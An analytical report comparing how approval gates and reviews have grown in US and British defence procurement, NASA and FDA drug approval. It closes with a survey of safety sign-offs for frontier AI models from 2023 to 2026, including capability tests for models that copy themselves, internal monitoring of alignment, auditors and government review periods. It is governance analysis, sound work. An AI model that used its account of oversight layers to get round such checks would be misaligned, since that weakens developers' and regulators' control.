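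If the number of reviews had a large effect on cost, that effect should have been visible after some of these changes. A smaller effect could easily be hidden. Officials may also have changed the reviews without changing the consequences for a programme that did badly in one.

GAO's 2006 report supports this second explanation. It examined 23 major programmes that entered development between October 2000 and December 2004, when policy required managers to gather enough knowledge before each large commitment. Nearly 80 per cent had skipped the first major decision review. Of the programmes that had held a design review, where officials check whether a design is ready to build, half had held it before the design was mature. By the end of 2005, ten of the 23 programmes were expected either to exceed their planned development costs by more than 30 per cent or to deliver their first usable weapons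 at least a year late.

The Pentagon had set no specific criteria for passing the gates. Decision makers could approve a programme with immature technology, and often did not record why. This lowers d, the chance that a review stops a faulty programme, in the earlier formula for a gate's value. If the Secretary in the missile example stopped only one in four of the faulty designs that reviewers found, d would fall from 0.8 to 0.2 and the average saving from $320 million to $80 million. The programme office would still have to do the same amount of preparation.

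GAO recommended specific criteria at each decision point and a written reason for every approval. The Pentagon agreed only in part. GAO's changes would have added paperwork, but they might have made the existing reviews more useful without adding another. They also risked the stopping and starting that the Defense Science Board panel had warned of in 1969.

GAO's figures show that the number of reviews is a poor measure of oversight, because a programme can hold a review on time and learn little from it. They do not prove that holding design reviews too early caused the overruns. A service in a hurry might hold a review too soon and also accept an unrealistic budget, and the budget alone could produce an overrun.

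### Delay and waste on both routes

The middle tier was supposed to avoid the delays of the ordinary process, but in 2025 GAO found that middle-tier programmes were late too. Some planned to deliver a first usable weapon several years after their time in the middle tier ended. GAO also looked at seven former middle-tier programmes that had started with immature technology, and none was ready for production or fielding when its middle-tier effort ended.

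Immature technology explains much of the trouble. The 2026 assessment shows that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. GAO examined eight programmes still on the route and found that seven had technologies that needed more development. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that such efforts keep exceeding their five-year deadline.

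GAO therefore recommended that the Pentagon require mature technology at the start, or have programmes develop the immature parts separately. The Pentagon agreed. In effect, this makes entry to the fast route depend on a check of technological maturity that Congress had added to the ordinary process in 2009. The check is worth restoring because a programme that has to invent its main component is unlikely to finish in five years, however few people review it.

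The ordinary route was no faster. In the 2025 assessment, major programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first capability, 18 months longer than the year before. By 2026 the average had passed 12 years. The headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) wrongly presents this total delivery time as a delay. The article reports that costs rose at 46 of 72 programmes, by a total of $122 billion, and fell at 16, by a total of $47 billion.

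GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026), prepared for a House subcommittee, gives examples of waste from both the middle tier and the ordinary route. The Army used the middle tier for IVAS, an augmented-reality headset, and made nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. On the ordinary route, the Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, before cancelling it in April 2026. The Navy committed over $3.4 billion to six Constellation-class frigates before it had finished the basic design, and stopped work on four of them in November 2025.

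GAO blames this mainly on incentives. Officials have to secure money years ahead, before they understand a programme well, and they fear losing any money they don't spend. Programmes then pass their early milestone reviews on what GAO calls "paperwork and promises", with too little evidence that the product works. If GAO is right, adding or removing reviews alone would not fix the main problem. But GAO chose these cases because they were wasteful, so they cannot show how often reviews fail, or how many bad programmes reviews stopped before they became expensive.

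Reviews are no less frequent at the leading firms that GAO recommends as models. These firms reassess the case for each product at least every six months, which would come to at least 24 reviews over a 12-year weapons programme. But they change the plan as they learn, drop technologies that are not working, and hold back the largest sums until they have a design that works. Frequent reviews seem manageable when each needs little preparation and the next payment actually depends on its outcome.

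### Why fast and slow programmes are hard to compare

Services choose which programmes to send down the fast middle-tier route. If they choose the easier ones, that route will look good whatever its rules are, so comparing it with the ordinary route doesn't show the effect of having fewer reviews.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how large this error can be. Suppose that reviews have no effect at all, and that a programme slips by one year if its technology is mature at the start and by four years if it is not. On the middle tier, 45 per cent of programmes (18 of 40) started with immature technology. The average delay would be

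0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.35 years

For the ordinary route, take 75 per cent as the share with immature technology, which is close to what GAO found in 2006. The average delay would then be

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25 years

The fast route would appear to save almost 11 months per programme, even though its lighter reviews had no effect. In practice, light review could instead look worse than it is if a service used the fast route for its most urgent weapons and accepted more technical risk.

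The mix of programmes also changes over time. In 2026 GAO found that the cost of the middle-tier portfolio had risen mainly because more of the largest and most time-consuming programmes were using that route. A rise in delays could come from the same change.

The two groups also overlap, because a prototype can spend five years on the middle tier and then move to the ordinary route for further development. GAO's 12-year average in 2025 included major programmes that had started on the middle tier, so the figure for the slow route partly reflects the fast one.

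Before-and-after comparisons are also hard to interpret. Policy is revised about every three years, so a weapon that takes 12 years would be subject to roughly four versions of the rules, and nobody could say which of them made it late. The 2025 overhaul is too recent to have a visible effect on deliveries, and GAO's 2026 assessment relied largely on programme data from 2025 and earlier. Staffing changed at the same time. Most programmes reported workforce problems to GAO, and most were not replacing the people who left. If programmes run late in the next few years, the new rules and the missing staff will both be plausible causes.

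The Army's test of its new release process was better designed. Before new equipment goes to soldiers, an official has to decide that it is safe, suitable and possible to support in the field. ExecutiveGov's *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (2026) describes a six-month pilot with 26 programmes that began in autumn 2025. Programmes chose requirements from a library based on factors such as urgency and complexity, and agreed early with the functional staff on the evidence each requirement would need. A control group allowed the Army to compare time and workload.

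The Army reported less administrative work, faster decisions and better cooperation with the safety, testing and logistics staff. In July 2026 it extended the approach to all its programmes and gave the release decision to the portfolio executives. These results are self-reported, and they are weaker evidence if the offices that joined the pilot were those most eager to move quickly.

They are also weak evidence about the equipment itself, since a fault that the old process would have caught may take years of use to appear, and somebody would have to be looking for it. The head of the Army's Rapid Equipping Force from 2010 to 2013 complains in The Cipher Brief that nobody in the reformed system measures whether weapons work once soldiers have them.

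## Growth and restraint in British defence, NASA and drug approval

The Pentagon may be a poor guide to how reviews multiply elsewhere, because its budget is enormous, its rules change about every three years, and Congress follows individual weapons closely. Comparison with three other approval systems helps show how much of its record is specific to the Pentagon. Britain's Ministry of Defence buys the same kinds of weapon under a different form of government. NASA builds equally complicated machines, but far fewer of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has had review deadlines since 1992, backed by fees from those companies.

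### British defence: from three approvals to two and back

British officials divided weapons projects into stages before Packard did. *Review of Acquisition for the Secretary of State for Defence* (Gray, 2009), an independent study of procurement, dates their five-stage process to a 1961 report. A second report, in 1968, required each project to finish one stage before entering the next.

The UK government's *Strategic Defence Review* of 1998 called for a radical rethink, because auditors had found that major projects were an average of 37 months late. The resulting reform, "smart procurement", reduced formal approvals from three to two. These were Initial Gate, during the concept phase, and Main Gate, after officials had assessed the options and before the demonstration phase. Both began in April 1999, according to a minister's parliamentary answer in Hansard.

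The two gates lasted 21 years. In April 2020 the ministry replaced them with three business cases, as described in *The UK Ministry of Defence’s Adoption of the Government-Wide System for Project Approvals*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI. The first, the strategic outline case, was new. The outline and full business cases took over from the old gates. All three must cover strategy, economics, commercial arrangements, finance and management, each in more depth than the last.

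The ministry added the third gate because the Treasury wanted one approval system for the whole government, much as a White House circular had led the Pentagon to add milestone 0 in 1977. Staff had to learn a 120-page Treasury guide as well as the ministry's own rules. Projects that had already passed Initial Gate stayed on the old system, so some senior staff had to work with both. Trevor Taylor of RUSI thought the extra stage might slow projects down or speed up the later stages by involving senior people sooner. No published comparison shows which happened.

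There is also no British equivalent of GAO's count of staff days, briefings and levels of review. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *It is broke — and it’s time to fix it* (2023) calls the system "highly bureaucratic, overly stratified, far too ponderous", but that judgement rests on witnesses and case studies, which do not establish that there were more layers in 2023 than in 1999.

### How much of the British delay came from approvals

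Gray found that the average programme took 80 per cent longer than officials had forecast at the first approval, a delay of about five years, and cost 40 per cent more. Most of this growth was already forecast by Main Gate, the larger of the two approval decisions, when the expected duration had risen by 54 per cent and the expected cost by 27 per cent. Yet the ministry cancelled fewer than 5 per cent of projects after Initial Gate. As with the American design reviews that GAO criticised in 2006, officials rarely stopped a project because of what the reviews showed.

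The ministry's approvals were also slow. Gray compared it with British Airways, which could run a competition for a $5 billion aircraft order with about 20 people and choose a supplier within 12 months. The ministry's competitions and approvals took several years, and it sometimes signed the contract a year after choosing the contractor. At the airline, one person had the authority to bring every department to agreement. The airline probably had an easier task, because airliners are finished products with many other buyers, but Gray doubted that this explained much of the difference.

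Gray blamed most of the delay on money. Each armed service had an incentive to ask for too much equipment and to underestimate its cost. When the bills exceeded the budget, the ministry slowed everything down, and Gray estimated that this wasted between £900 million and £2.2 billion a year. A former naval commodore also argues in Forces News that the ministry often delays projects to balance its books, even when it could go faster. If they are right, a project that got through its reviews a year earlier might spend much of that year waiting for funds.

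Some evidence suggests that the 1998 reform helped. On Gray's index of duration, which starts at 100 at Initial Gate, projects run on the reform's principles slipped by 20 points after Main Gate, compared with 32 for other projects. Their costs ended slightly below the Main Gate forecast, while those of the other projects rose by 27 points. But the reformed projects in the duration sample cost £134 million on average, and the others £930 million. Smaller projects are usually easier to keep on time, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the reform.

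Gray wanted to keep both gates, and most of his proposals added checks: a new committee to control the equipment plan, an annual outside audit, compulsory independent cost estimates and more staff to scrutinise business cases. The main check he proposed to cut was "assurance", a process that he thought duplicated the scrutiny.

### British time targets, 2024 to 2026

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2021 that 13 programmes expected a combined delay of 21 years, or about 19 months each. That average is lower than the 37 months of 1997 or Gray's five years, but the three figures cover different projects and probably count from different starting points. The Ministry of Defence later told the Defence Committee that its average time to deliver equipment to the front line had fallen by a year in the two years to December 2022. A change in the mix of projects could explain that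 fall, and neither the 2021 figure nor the ministry's separates out the time spent on approvals.

More reporting may not help if every report is too optimistic, as happened with the army's Ajax armoured vehicle. Clive Sheldon, a barrister who investigated the programme, found excessive optimism in its quarterly reports, its notes to the Investment Approvals Committee and its submissions to ministers. They left out dissent, including the programme director's more realistic view of when the vehicle would be ready.

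In February 2024 ministers announced another reform, the "integrated procurement model". Their statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 7th March 2024* (2024), listed Ajax among a series of troubled programmes. The model brought in experts to challenge programmes at the start, and set default times of five years for large equipment and three for digital projects. Improvements would follow once a basic version was in use.

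A new government replaced these defaults with targets for the time between identifying a need and signing the first contract. According to the UK Defence Journal, the ministry has aimed since 1 April 2026 to cut that time from six years to two for major platforms such as frigates and tanks, and from three years to one for upgrades to sensors, communications and weapons. Uncrewed systems and similar commercial products have a three-month target. Andy Start, who ran the ministry's procurement organisation, called the cut from six years to two "challenging, but doable".

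It is too early to judge the results. The targets cover only the period before a contract, so officials could meet them by signing earlier with a less mature design, and the project could then run late. Airforce Technology's *Industry relief over UK DIP tempered by lack of detail* reports that the investment plan published on 30 June 2026 contained no procurement schedules, which will make it harder for outsiders to check whether projects are on time.

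British defence procurement has been fastest when purchases were urgent. The Defence Committee praised the ministry for buying equipment quickly for operations in Afghanistan and for Ukraine, and noted that officials kept bureaucracy to a minimum in both cases. Gray had also observed that a time limit forced buyers to decide what they wanted and stop changing it. But urgent purchases are mostly of equipment that already exists or needs only small changes, so a new frigate designed under the same rules would carry much more technical risk.

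### NASA's six decisions and their many reviews

NASA separates permission to continue from the technical reviews that inform it. Under its main rulebook for space projects, NPR 7120.5, a project needs a decision at each of six "key decision points", lettered A to F after the phases they open. The agency's associate administrator makes the decision for the largest projects, and the head of the relevant mission directorate usually makes it for the others.

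| Decision point | Phase it opens | Main reviews beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A | Concept and technology development | Mission concept |
| B | Preliminary design | System requirements; mission or system definition |
| C | Final design and fabrication | Preliminary design |
| D | Assembly, testing and launch | Critical design; system integration |
| E | Operations | Operational readiness; flight or mission readiness |
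| F | Closing the mission down | Decommissioning |

That makes nine main reviews for six decisions, not counting test readiness reviews, checks after launch or reviews of individual subsystems. An independent panel, the standing review board, conducts most of these reviews and reports its findings, but it cannot authorise or stop the project. Counting every NASA review as a gate would therefore greatly overstate how often a project needs permission.

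Decision C matters most because that is when NASA commits, publicly and to Congress, to a cost and a launch date. Before then, the agency can still drop a project fairly cheaply.

The early editions of NASA's rulebook, from 1998 onwards, described broad processes of formulation, approval, implementation and evaluation. The 2007 edition set out the lettered phases and six decision points. The 2012 and 2021 editions kept all six points but added to the questions projects had to answer. In 2009 NASA began to require an estimate of the probability that a project would meet both its budget and its schedule, and projects normally had to plan for a 70 per cent chance of doing so. The 2012 edition wrote this requirement into the rulebook for decision C, and the 2021 edition extended it to further points in the life of projects costing over $1 billion. The 2012 edition also introduced a matrix in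 which each project lists the requirements and explains any that it intends to change or skip.

There was good reason for the cost analysis. NASA confirmed the James Webb Space Telescope in 2008 at about $5 billion, with launch planned for 2014. *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel* (2010), the report of a panel led by John Casani, found that the confirmed budget did not reflect the project's own latest estimate or its known problems, and that headquarters had failed to notice. The telescope was launched in December 2021, and its total cost was nearly $10 billion. The panel blamed budgeting and management and praised the technical work, so another engineering review would probably not have helped.

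No published study appears to compare the faults NASA's reviews found with the staff time they took. GAO has assessed the agency's major projects every year since 2009, but it mainly tracks cost and schedule, which depend on far more than reviews. NASA is therefore good evidence that an agency can hold the number of formal decisions steady for many years, but much weaker evidence about the burden of each one.

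### Drug trials and the 1992 deadlines

A drug company must send the FDA its laboratory, animal and manufacturing data before it tests a new drug in people. The company may begin testing after 30 days unless the agency objects. Phase 1 trials typically give the drug to 20 to 100 people to study its safety and dosage. Phase 2 trials give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in several hundred to 3,000 patients.

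A drug company can move from one trial phase to the next without the FDA's approval, provided the FDA does not object. Companies usually meet FDA staff before phase 3, and the FDA can halt a trial at any time. To sell the drug, however, the company must apply for approval. The FDA must then decide whether the evidence shows that the drug is safe and effective, and its silence does not count as approval.

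A 1962 law gave the FDA 180 days to act on a drug application but did not provide enough staff, and by the late 1980s a typical review took more than two years. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for applications and use the money to hire about 600 more staff. In return, the FDA undertook to decide 90 per cent of ordinary applications within 12 months, and of priority ones within six, by 1997. It later cut the ordinary limit to ten months.

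If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug is not approved automatically. The agency can also meet the deadline by rejecting an application or asking for more evidence. But the fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, so the agency has a strong reason to meet its deadlines, and it has usually done so. The fee for a full application was $100,000 in 1993 and about $4.3 million in the 2025 financial year.

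GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) reports that the median approval time for standard applications fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The deadline itself may not have caused this. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that staff numbers were the main influence on review times, whether companies or Congress paid for the staff. The 180-day limit had already shown that a deadline achieves little without enough staff, but nobody has tested whether the FDA would speed up if it had the staff and no deadline.

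### Whether deadlines weakened safety checks

Withdrawals are a crude test of drug safety. GAO found that, of the 193 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved from 1985 to 1992, companies later withdrew six for safety reasons, or 3.1 per cent. Of the 259 approved from 1993 to 2000, they withdrew nine, or 3.5 per cent. One fewer withdrawal in the second group would have made the rates almost identical. These figures rule out a very large rise in dangerous approvals but not a moderate one, especially since the newer drugs had been on sale for less time.

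*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals had begun to cluster in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal compared with drugs approved at other times, and were also more likely to receive a serious new warning. FDA staff replied that some of the dates were wrong and that the agency's own data did not support the finding. The researchers corrected their data but maintained that approvals just before a deadline were linked to later safety problems.

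Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. Downing and colleagues (2017) give some support to both sides in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*. Of 222 new drugs and biological products, 71 later had a withdrawal, a serious new warning or a safety alert. These events were nearly twice as frequent when approval came close to the deadline, but less than half as frequent when the whole review took under 200 days.

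Fast review was therefore not dangerous in itself, probably because reviewers finish quickly when the evidence is clear. But rushing a doubtful case to meet a deadline may well be dangerous. An agency could reduce that risk by making deadlines easy to extend for difficult applications, though with too many extensions it would effectively have no deadline.

### What grew while the clock held

The deadline applies to the FDA's work after it receives an application, so companies and regulators can still add work before that. The agency had three types of formal meeting with companies by the late 1990s and six by 2022, partly because it had created separate types for very early advice and for short questions on one or two issues. The 2012 renewal also added a mid-review update and a late meeting for the newest kinds of drug. It kept the ten-month limit for these drugs but counted it from 60 days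 after submission, so a company would wait about a year.

Phase 3 drug trials also grew between 2001–2005 and 2011–2015. The average number of procedures in a trial plan rose by about 70 per cent, and the number of outcomes measured rose from seven to 13 (Getz and Campo, 2017, *Trends in clinical trial design complexity*). The FDA did not ask for all of these additions. Companies also collect data for foreign regulators, insurers and marketing, and newer drugs may need more complicated tests.

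The deadline covers only a small part of the time from first trial to approval. As a rough calculation, suppose that human trials take six and a half years (78 months) and review takes 27 months, for a total of 105. Cutting the review to 14 months saves 13 months, or 12 per cent. Added requirements that made the trials one-sixth longer would cancel that saving, even if the FDA met every deadline.

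The extra meetings may still be worth having, because a company that learns before phase 3 that it is measuring the wrong outcome can avoid an expensive failure. Unlike most of the Pentagon's pre-briefs, these meetings are also with the agency that will decide.

### The five measures compared

| Measure | British defence | NASA | US drug approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Three before 1999, then two, then three from 2020 | Six in the 2007, 2012 and 2021 rules | One compulsory approval throughout; a 30-day wait before human trials |
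| Questions per gate | Five subjects in each business case since 2020; no earlier count | Cost and schedule analysis added in 2009 and extended in 2021 | Outcomes measured in a phase 3 trial up from 7 to 13 in about a decade |
| Reviewers | No count over time | No count over time | About 600 more staff under the 1992 law |
| Documents | 120-page Treasury guide added in 2020; no total | Compliance matrix added in 2012; no total | No total; procedures per phase 3 trial up about 70 per cent |
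| Preparation time | No measure; target to cut time to contract from six years to two | No measure | Review down from about 27 to 14 months; no limit on the time before it |

The American defence record looks fairly typical in one respect. In British defence, at NASA and in drug development, the number of formal gates stayed about the same or changed by one. The work attached to those gates clearly grew at NASA and in drug development, but the British evidence is too thin to say how much it grew there.

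Of the possible restraints, a funded deadline has the best evidence. The FDA's deadline, funded by fees, held for more than thirty years and roughly halved review times in its first decade, whereas the unfunded limit of 1962 had failed. But it restrained only the part of the process that it timed. Britain's new targets have a similar weakness and also lack dedicated funding.

Having a single decision-maker seems to help settle arguments, as at British Airways, but it didn't stop questions from multiplying at NASA, where the rules gave each decision to one official. Britain's "senior responsible owners" answer to Parliament for their projects, but RUSI points out that they control little or no money and cannot give orders to the people who provide the training, staff and buildings a new weapon needs.

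Britain's urgent purchases stayed quick because their scope was limited. Buyers asked for something specific that mostly existed already. The FDA's 30-day check before human trials is similarly narrow, since the agency decides only whether a trial may safely begin and waits until later to assess whether the drug works.

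## The sign-offs a frontier AI model passes, 2023 to late 2026

A developer takes a frontier model through several steps to public release, and a safety sign-off can come before any of them. The developer first pretrains the model on a very large amount of text and other data, then trains it further to do useful work and follow instructions. Employees begin using the model inside the company, sometimes to help build its successor. The developer may then offer it to selected outside organisations, often called trusted partners, and finally to everyone.

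In 2023, developers mostly promised checks before release. By the end of 2026, nearly every step had an adopted or proposed check, although few were legally binding. The table lists the main changes.

| Date | Change | Who decides | Stage | Scope | Time allowed | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Added: Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Before release | Dangerous capabilities | None set | Voluntary |
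| Aug 2024 | Added: US testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer, after government tests | Before and after release | Major new models | None set | Voluntary |
| Oct 2024 | Loosened: Anthropic's promise to define its next safety level early | Anthropic | Before riskier models | Safety levels | None set | Voluntary |
| Jan 2025 | Dropped: federal duty to report safety tests | Nobody; reporting only | Training and testing | Largest models | None set | Had been binding |
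| Jan 2026 | Added: California's SB 53 | The developer | Before release | Catastrophic risks | None set | Binding, without state approval |
| Feb 2026 | Dropped: Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic | Development | Models without adequate safeguards | None set | Voluntary |
| 2 June 2026 | Added: federal access to models | The developer; the government decides which models count | Before release to trusted partners | Cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days | Voluntary |
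| June 2026 | Added in one case: export controls on two Anthropic models | US government | After release | Security | Lasted 19 days | Binding |
| Summer 2026 | Added in one case: staged release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, with the US government | Before full release | No published criteria | Lasted two weeks | Informal |
| Aug 2026 | Added: EU enforcement powers | European Commission | Mainly after release | Systemic risks | None set | Binding |
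| Sept 2026 | Added: evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic; evaluators report | Training onwards | Safety practices | Continuous | Voluntary |
| 29 Sept 2026 | Added: White House accord | Each company, with an auditor and a board committee | Training and deployment | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | None set | Voluntary |
| 30 Nov 2026 | Added: Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic | Before use in AI research | New frontier models | 14 days | Voluntary trial |
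| 30 Nov 2026 | Proposed: federal law | Regulators, using official or licensed testers | Before training, internal use and release | Alignment, monitoring and security | 60 to 90 days before use in AI research | Proposed |

### Company promises and government tests, 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, and other leading developers followed with their own. Anthropic tests new models for dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves onto other computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results determine which level of protection, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), a model needs. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would not release a model until those protections were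 in place.

Anthropic wrote the rules for this gate, decided whether its own models had passed, and could change the rules later. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include "warning sign evaluations", tests for whether a model was getting close to the next level. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3 protections, under a policy that did not include those tests. The company told Obsolete that it had revised the policy in October 2024, which made the 2023 promise out of date, and that the current version did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The main list of revisions did not mention that Anthropic had loosened the promise, and readers could find the change only in a marked-up PDF.

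Anthropic made a bigger change, which needed nobody else's consent, on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

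The American government's early tests were voluntary too. Under President Biden, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The division, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

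Anthropic and OpenAI also signed agreements with CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements let NIST test major new models before and after public release, but the companies still decided whether to release them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or make the test results public.

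In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order did not require them to get approval. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, which left the federal government relying mainly on developers' cooperation.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed his own order on frontier models, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. The official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement that works roughly as follows:

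1. Officials develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials whether a model is over the threshold. If so, it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners to receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
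5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The 30 days come before the fourth step. Under the order, the government has access "before [developers] plan to release such models to other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service reads the passage the same way. The order sets no length for the partner stage, which people leave out when they describe the order as a 30-day review before release. If a developer used all 30 days and then limited the model to its partners for another two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

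The number of days was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft rejected in May allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some people in the industry wanted to cut this to 14. The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials who must be consulted.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not count as a covered frontier model merely because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The threshold depends on what a model can do, so a developer may not know whether its model is covered until after training. The earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, which a developer can estimate before training begins.

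De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that computation is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms and later training can make a model more capable without much more computing. She still wants the government to use a published computing threshold as a first screen, and to test the models for dangerous capabilities as well. Developers could then predict whether they would face a review, and officials could keep the details of their tests secret.

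Section 3 of the order expressly rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence, permit or approval for developing or releasing AI models, and it does not stop a developer from refusing to take part. However, the order leaves officials' existing legal powers intact, so Section 3 does not prevent them from stopping a model under another law, which they did that same month.

### Withdrawals and staged releases in summer 2026

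In June the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. According to Fortune (2026), this effectively took both models off the market. Anthropic worked with officials to strengthen the models' security before making them available again.

De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. The Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such orders affect companies' willingness to cooperate. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its products for that long may well see a "voluntary" review differently.

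De Mooy notes that businesses building on Anthropic's models learned from the shutdown, without warning, that the government could switch off an important supplier. The government had published no criteria for the decision and defined no process for reinstating a model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a milder delay. The government worked closely with OpenAI on the release, and the company rolled the model out over two weeks. De Mooy argues that this case left unclear when a review period starts, why officials may extend it, and what happens when it ends. She also reports that about 100 organisations had approval for early access under the government's informal process, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

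At least one developer was already using limited releases on its own initiative when the June order gave the government a part in that stage. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the order that Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and big technology companies, and was adding another 150 organisations.

### The framework that stayed private

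The White House reviewed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. According to CBS News, the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September. It had not done so by 13 October either, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about the framework.

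Conner asks, among other things, which models the framework covers and who has access to it. His title describes the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system, which is much stronger than the order's wording supports. He may be right about how it works in practice, but outsiders cannot check this against the framework. They do not know whether officials have kept to the 30-day limit, added subjects beyond cyber capabilities, or attached conditions to a release.

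He also asks whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. The answer matters most for Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. American officials have asked that their own testers see new models before the British institute does. If the British institute had to wait for the Americans to finish, the two reviews could not run at the same time.

De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model by default. Officials who wanted more time would have to name the law that allowed it and give their reasons. She would also limit them to a short list of decisions, such as approval, approval with conditions, or a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence.

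### State and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it, but the state does not approve the model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy. He suspects that companies will write one document for the law and another that they actually use.

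New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can ask for documents, run its own tests, fine the developer, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act, as adopted, set these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026. A developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

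Members of Congress have proposed federal requirements too. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems.

### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary.

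The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are supposed to prevent models from hacking other systems.
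- An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

These layers add reviewers, but it is less clear that they add required approvals, because the quoted passages don't require the auditor or the board committee to approve a model before training or release. A company could satisfy the auditor by showing that its controls work as designed, even if the design is too weak.

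The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They also accepted that turning the four layers into law might make sense later.

In October 2026, Trump created a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the group has 120 days to make recommendations on matters including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches. The recommendations are therefore due in early 2027, unless the administration gives the group more time.

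### Checks before training and internal use

In September, developers' own promises began to cover earlier stages of development. OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs continue, which would add a sign-off during training.

That month Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to employees' access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI later made a similar commitment.

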